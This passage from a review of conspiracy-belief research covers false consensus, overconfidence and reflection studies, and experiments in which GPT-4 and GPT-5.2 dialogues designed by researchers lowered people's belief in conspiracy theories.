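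Rand offered no data for this conjecture. It would explain how believers can overestimate agreement for years when their own families could correct them. If it is right, believers whose relatives argue with them should make better estimates than those whose relatives stay politely silent. However, it applies only to people who talk about their theories, since those who never mention them get no polite silence to mistake for agreement.

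Simply coming across a theory may be enough to make some people think that others believe it. Psychologists have long known that people find a claim more believable once they have seen it, a pattern called the illusory truth effect. *Misinformation Distorts Perceived Social Consensus, and Interventions Help Correct It* reports that seeing a false claim also made participants think that more people believe it, and that this effect was as large as the effect on their own belief.

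Newer experiments found a similar effect for conspiracy theories, in which reading one raised people's estimates of how many others believe it. Dolan (2026) reports on the work, which appeared in the *European Journal of Social Psychology*, in *People who believe conspiracy theories overestimate how many others agree*. Participants in the earlier surveys also had to read each claim to rate it, so the surveys may have raised their estimates a little, though surely not from 8 percent to 61 percent.

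### Whether perceived agreement increases belief

The name "false consensus" suggests that people form a belief first and then assume others share it. But people could also accept a theory partly because they think it is popular.

Surveys can't settle this. In the three British studies, people who thought their own group believed in conspiracy theories were much more likely to believe in them too, while what they thought an out-group believed made no difference. Greenburgh, Liefgreen and colleagues (2022) found a similar pattern in *Factors affecting conspiracy theory endorsement in paranoia*. They asked 1,000 Americans to rate conspiratorial explanations of harmful events and say whether people similar to them would endorse each one. Those who endorsed an explanation were more likely to say that similar people would too. The researchers had expected this link to be weaker among more paranoid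 people, who tend to avoid others, but it was not.

Both results fit either direction. They also don't show that anyone was mistaken about their own group, since people similar to a believer may well be believers. Greenburgh and colleagues asked for a yes, no or unsure rather than a percentage, so their study doesn't measure how far off people were.

Experiments give better evidence that perceived popularity affects belief. *Social Prevalence Is Rationally Integrated in Belief Updating*, by Orticio, Martí and Kidd, reports two experiments in which people who came to think a belief was more common also came to endorse it more. The change depended on how unsure they were to begin with. A rational person would treat other people's opinions this way, as evidence that counts for more when there is little other evidence.

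The 2026 experiments apply the same idea to conspiracy theories. Dolan explains that people who are unsure how to interpret an event often look at what others think, and treat a popular view as more likely to be right. If reading a theory makes it seem popular, and seeming popular makes it more believable, a reader can become more convinced without meeting another believer. In one of the experiments, showing people statistics on how few others endorsed the claims reduced their own belief. *Misinformation Distorts Perceived Social Consensus, and Interventions Help Correct It* reports that this kind of information also reduced people's belief in false claims and their estimates of how many others believed them.

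These findings give the false consensus effect practical importance beyond its link to overconfidence. If believers rely partly on the mistaken belief that most people agree with them, telling them the real numbers removes some of the support for their views. It is less clear that this would work on the most overconfident believers, who have the most to learn from the figures but may also be the quickest to assume the figures are wrong.

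The method also depends on the theory being unpopular. It suits the Sandy Hook claim, which 8 percent of the sample believed. But for the roughly 18 claims that had majority support, doubters who saw accurate statistics would learn that most people disagree with them, and some might start to believe.

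## Experiments on changing minds: lowering overconfidence and talking with an AI

The surveys in *Overconfidently conspiratorial* show that overconfidence and conspiracy belief are correlated, but not that one causes the other. To test whether overconfidence causes conspiracy belief, researchers have to change people's confidence and see whether their beliefs also change.

*Nobody Knows Better* (2026), a paper in *Applied Cognitive Psychology*, reports a survey and an experiment. In the survey, people who were overconfident about their general knowledge, or about climate change, believed more in climate conspiracy theories. (Bowes and Fazio had found no significant link for trivia.) In the experiment, the researchers manipulated overconfidence and measured belief in COVID-19 conspiracy theories. They found no evidence that the manipulation affected belief.

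How much this counts against Pennycook's proposal depends on how far the manipulation shifted people's confidence, because a weak manipulation could easily produce a null result even if the proposal were correct. Even if the correlation of .34 between image-task estimates and conspiracy belief were entirely causal, the most generous assumption, a small increase in confidence of a fifth of a standard deviation would raise belief by only about 0.07 standard deviations. Researchers would need about 3,400 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that effect. If the manipulation raised confidence by half a standard deviation, they would need about 540 per group.

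Another reason to expect little from this kind of experiment is that most participants had presumably heard the COVID-19 theories long before the study. On Pennycook's account, overconfident people accept a theory because they don't check it when they first come across it, and a brief change in confidence during the study can't alter that first reaction.

The third study tested the opposite direction, whether conspiracy theories make people overconfident. Participants read a conspiracy theory about the 2019 death in jail of Jeffrey Epstein, a financier and sex offender, but did not become more overconfident. This is only weak evidence against the idea that believers come to feel unusually perceptive, because that feeling would come from years of thinking they had seen through a lie rather than from reading about one.

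The researchers also found signs that reading the theory was more strongly linked to believing it among overconfident people. They conclude that overconfidence may make people more susceptible to the conspiracy theories they encounter, rather than directly producing conspiracy beliefs. This is close to what Pennycook's group originally proposed. The researchers looked for this pattern only after seeing the data, so a new study needs to confirm it.

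### Asking believers to reflect

Another approach is to get believers to examine how good their reasons are. People tend to overestimate how well they can explain things, and they often become less sure once they try. Meyer, Enders and colleagues (2024) applied this approach to conspiracy theories in *Using an AI-powered "street epistemologist" chatbot and reflection tasks*. Street epistemology means asking people how they reached a belief, without arguing against it.

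The researchers had 2,036 Americans rate seven conspiracy theories from 0 to 10. They then randomly assigned three-quarters of the participants to think about one theory they agreed with, preferably one they had rated near 8. One group listed reasons for believing the theory, a second listed reservations about it, and a third talked with a chatbot that asked about both but offered no facts of its own. For comparison, a fourth group listed reservations about an ordinary food claim, such as that spicy food is good for the metabolism.

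All four groups became less sure of the claim they had considered, and the changes did not differ significantly between groups. But the experiment had no control group that did nothing, and some of the drop would probably have happened anyway. The researchers had chosen claims that people rated highly, and people who give a high rating often give a slightly lower one the next time, whatever they do in between. This would also help explain why listing reasons in favour of a theory seemed to lower confidence about as much as listing doubts.

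Even if reflection caused the whole drop, it affected the food claims about as much as the conspiracy theories. Reflection may make people less sure of any claim they think about, true or false.

In the experiment, people who called it "extremely important" that their view was accurate did not change significantly in any group. Meyer and colleagues suspect that the question really measured how sure people were that they were right. If so, the most confident believers changed least. The third of participants most inclined toward conspiracy thinking in general also did not change significantly. However, the researchers did not measure overconfidence on unrelated tests.

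### From overconfidence to AI dialogues

If people believe conspiracy theories because they are mistaken and don't know it, rather than because the theories meet a need, then good counterevidence should change some of their minds. This idea connects the overconfidence research to the experiments in which Costello, Pennycook and Rand had people discuss their theories with an AI.

It is less clear that one project led to the other. The overconfidence preprint appeared in December 2022, and the first dialogue experiment took place in January 2024. Rand connected the two in his Pioneers of AI interview. But the 2024 paper doesn't cite the preprint, and neither does *Just the Facts*, the follow-up by Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026).

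The 2024 paper gives a different rationale. Committed believers often know a lot about their theory, and two people can believe the same theory for different reasons. A standard rebuttal may therefore miss the evidence that convinced a particular person, but a language model can draw on a wide range of information to answer that person's own points. Costello and colleagues relate their results to Pennycook's earlier work on analytic thinking, not to overconfidence.

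Participants first described a conspiracy theory they found credible and explained what evidence had convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, condensed their answers into one sentence. Participants then rated how confident they were that the sentence was true, from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The researchers analysed only those who had described a genuine conspiracy theory and rated it at 50 or above.

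They then randomly assigned people to a treatment or control group, and told everyone that they were talking to an AI. For the treatment group, they gave the model the participant's theory, reasons and rating, and instructed it to persuade the participant that the theory was unsupported. The control group discussed the American medical system, firefighters, or cats and dogs with the model. The conversations had three rounds and lasted about eight minutes on average. Afterwards, participants rated the same sentence again.

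The two main experiments included 2,190 believers. Belief fell further in the treatment group than in the control group, by 16.8 points in the first experiment and 12.3 points in the second. In the first experiment, 27 percent of treated participants ended below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2 percent of the control group.

The researchers contacted participants in the first experiment again 10 days and two months later. Belief in the theory had not changed significantly since the conversation. About a third of participants had dropped out by then, but in the treatment group those who left had started with about the same level of belief as those who stayed.

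Treated participants also became slightly less likely to believe theories they hadn't discussed, by about 3 points on average. One possible reason is that the conversation made them less sure of their own judgement in general. Another is that many theories rest on similar assumptions, such as that governments can keep enormous secrets, so an argument against one assumption would weaken several theories at once.

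The AI could have persuaded people with invented evidence, so the researchers hired a professional fact-checker to examine 128 of its claims. The fact-checker rated 127 true and one misleading.

### Why the dialogues work

The 2024 results did not show why people had changed their minds. Participants might have trusted the AI because it seemed neutral, or responded to its patience, or been overwhelmed by the length of its replies. In *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues tested these possibilities by varying one feature of the conversation at a time. The first of two experiments had 1,290 participants and used GPT-4. The table shows how far belief fell in the main versions of the conversation.

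| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Standard dialogue | 10.9 |
| AI informs and doesn't try to persuade | 11.6 |
| AI keeps its replies short | 13.8 |
| Researchers present the conversation as a debate | 11.9 |
| Researchers warn that the AI will try to persuade | 9.1 |
| AI persuades without facts or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the last version did significantly worse than the standard dialogue. Some of its 3.8-point drop in belief is probably drift, since belief also fell by 1.4 points in the second experiment's control group. Subtracting 1.4 from the drops for both versions suggests that the AI was only about a quarter as effective without facts and reasoning.

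In that version, the AI still said that the theory was false but relied on stories, comparisons and appeals to feeling. It told a participant who thought the moon landing was faked that the theory was like a thrilling book or movie. This approach occasionally worked. One participant's belief that the government was hiding the truth about UFOs fell from 85 to 10 after the AI compared the idea to childhood stories about hidden treasure.

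This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of facts, though, because the instructions also ruled out logical argument and alternative explanations, and made the AI worse at answering what people had said. About 24 percent of participants in this group complained that the AI was off-topic or superficial, compared with 4 percent in the other groups. Some of the reduction in effect may therefore come from the AI avoiding the subject.

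The similar results for the other versions also don't rule out moderate differences. Each comparison could reliably detect only differences of at least 6 or 7 points or so, more than half of the standard effect. Friendliness or the appearance of neutrality might still contribute something, but the dialogues evidently don't depend on either.

The second experiment had 903 participants and used a newer model, GPT-5.2. Belief fell by 14.6 points after the standard dialogue and by 1.4 points in the control group. It fell by 11.8 points among participants who instead read a single message responding to their reasons and could not reply. After allowing for the control group, the message had about 79 percent of the dialogue's effect, though the true share could plausibly be from 58 to 101 percent.

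This makes it unlikely that the AI persuades people mainly by building a relationship with them or wearing them down. Costello and colleagues suggest that a human with comparable evidence could do about as well. Few people have that evidence, because believers name dozens of different theories and nobody is an expert on all of them.

The results are hard to reconcile with the strongest version of the needs-and-motives account, in which believers are immune to evidence. But they don't establish overconfidence as the alternative explanation, because someone who isn't overconfident and had never heard a good answer to their questions might also change their mind after reading one.

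### Who changes their mind

Most participants kept their belief. In the second experiment, 23 percent of the people who started above the midpoint ended below it after the standard dialogue. The average rating afterwards was still about 66. In the first experiment, 1,058 people explained their response to one of the versions that allowed facts, and 474 of them had not lowered their rating.

Overconfident people might be especially likely to resist persuasion, and Pennycook said in 2025 that the dialogues work less well on them. There seem to be no published figures for this, and neither of the two dialogue papers reports a measure of overconfidence.

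In 2024, Costello and colleagues examined intellectual humility, or willingness to accept that one might be wrong, which is roughly the opposite of overconfidence. But in the main paper, they name only trust in AI and trust in institutions as traits that consistently affected how well the dialogue worked.

The most relevant evidence in the 2026 paper comes from asking participants, before the conversation, whether they had seriously considered that their belief might be wrong. The dialogue lowered belief by 8.4 points relative to the control group among those who strongly disagreed that they had, and by 16.7 points among those who strongly agreed. This fits the idea that people who rarely suspect a mistake are harder to persuade. But the researchers tested many such questions, and the result was no longer significant once they corrected for that.

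The dialogue also worked less well on people who said the counterarguments they had heard before were weak. Overconfident people might call good arguments weak, but some participants may have heard only bad ones, and a few may have held theories closer to the truth. This result was also no longer statistically significant after the correction.

Actively open-minded thinking, the disposition to change one's beliefs when the evidence calls for it, is another indirect measure. People score low if they agree, for example, that their beliefs matter more than the evidence against them. Costello and colleagues analysed 623 participants from the first 2024 experiment and found that the dialogue's effect was 3.7 points larger for each additional standard deviation of open-mindedness. Even people one standard deviation below the average changed by about 12 points more than the control group.

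The researchers measured open-mindedness about 12 days after the conversation, so people who had changed their minds may have described themselves as more open-minded because of it. If so, the treatment group should have scored higher than the control group, but it did not. The statistical evidence for a link between open-mindedness and changing one's mind is also weak by one of the paper's measures. The Bayes factor was 1.09, which means the data were almost equally likely with or without the link.

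If the link is real, it might explain only a slightly weaker effect of the dialogue among overconfident people. In Binnendyk and Pennycook's data, overconfidence on the image task correlated at .26 with dogmatism, which is close to the opposite of open-mindedness. If overconfidence mattered only through closed-mindedness, and correlated with it about as strongly, a standard deviation more overconfidence would shrink the dialogue's effect by only about 1 point (.26 × 3.7). Overconfidence could also matter in other ways that these studies don't measure.

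The dialogues seem to work less well when the theory matters more to the person, as the needs account would predict. In the 2024 experiments, the effect was only 5.8 points among people who called the theory extremely important to their view of the world. In the second 2026 experiment, it was 9.8 points among people who rated their theory very to extremely important and 14.7 points among everyone else, though that difference was not significant. Motives may therefore make some believers harder, but not impossible, to persuade.

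The researchers also asked whether friends and family had told participants that they agreed with the theory. Such agreement had no reliable influence on how well the full dialogue worked. Among the quarter of participants who reported the most agreement, the dialogue still lowered belief by 7.3 points relative to the control group. That is well below the average of about 13, so the study doesn't rule out that agreement from friends and family makes people harder to persuade. It did predict a smaller effect for the single message.

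The dialogue worked about equally well on people who remembered hearing many counterarguments and people who remembered few, with no detectable difference between them. Rand suggests that believers rarely hear anyone object, so the dialogue might have been expected to work best on those who had heard the fewest objections. Many of the objections people hear may be too vague to change their minds, whereas the AI answered their specific points.

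None of these questions measured the false consensus effect, because people can know what their relatives think and still badly misjudge what the rest of the country thinks. The experiments also didn't test whether the dialogues changed people's estimates of how many others agree with them, or whether adding accurate figures would make the conversations more persuasive.

The dialogue was more effective for people who trusted AI more, by about 2 points for each step on a seven-point scale. The effect was still nearly 11 points among people with fairly low trust. Costello and colleagues also cite an experiment by Boissin and colleagues in which people changed their minds by about the same amount whether they thought they were talking to an AI or a human expert.

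As in the overconfidence surveys, everyone in these experiments was a paid online volunteer. The 2026 participants did not know in advance that the research concerned conspiracy theories, so they had not signed up to argue about their beliefs. Few left once they found out. In the second experiment, about 5 percent of those who began the standard dialogue dropped out before giving a final rating.

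Outside a study, believers would have to start a conversation with an AI themselves, without being paid. In 2024, Costello and colleagues thought that few entrenched believers would probably do this. Overconfident believers may be the least likely to do so.
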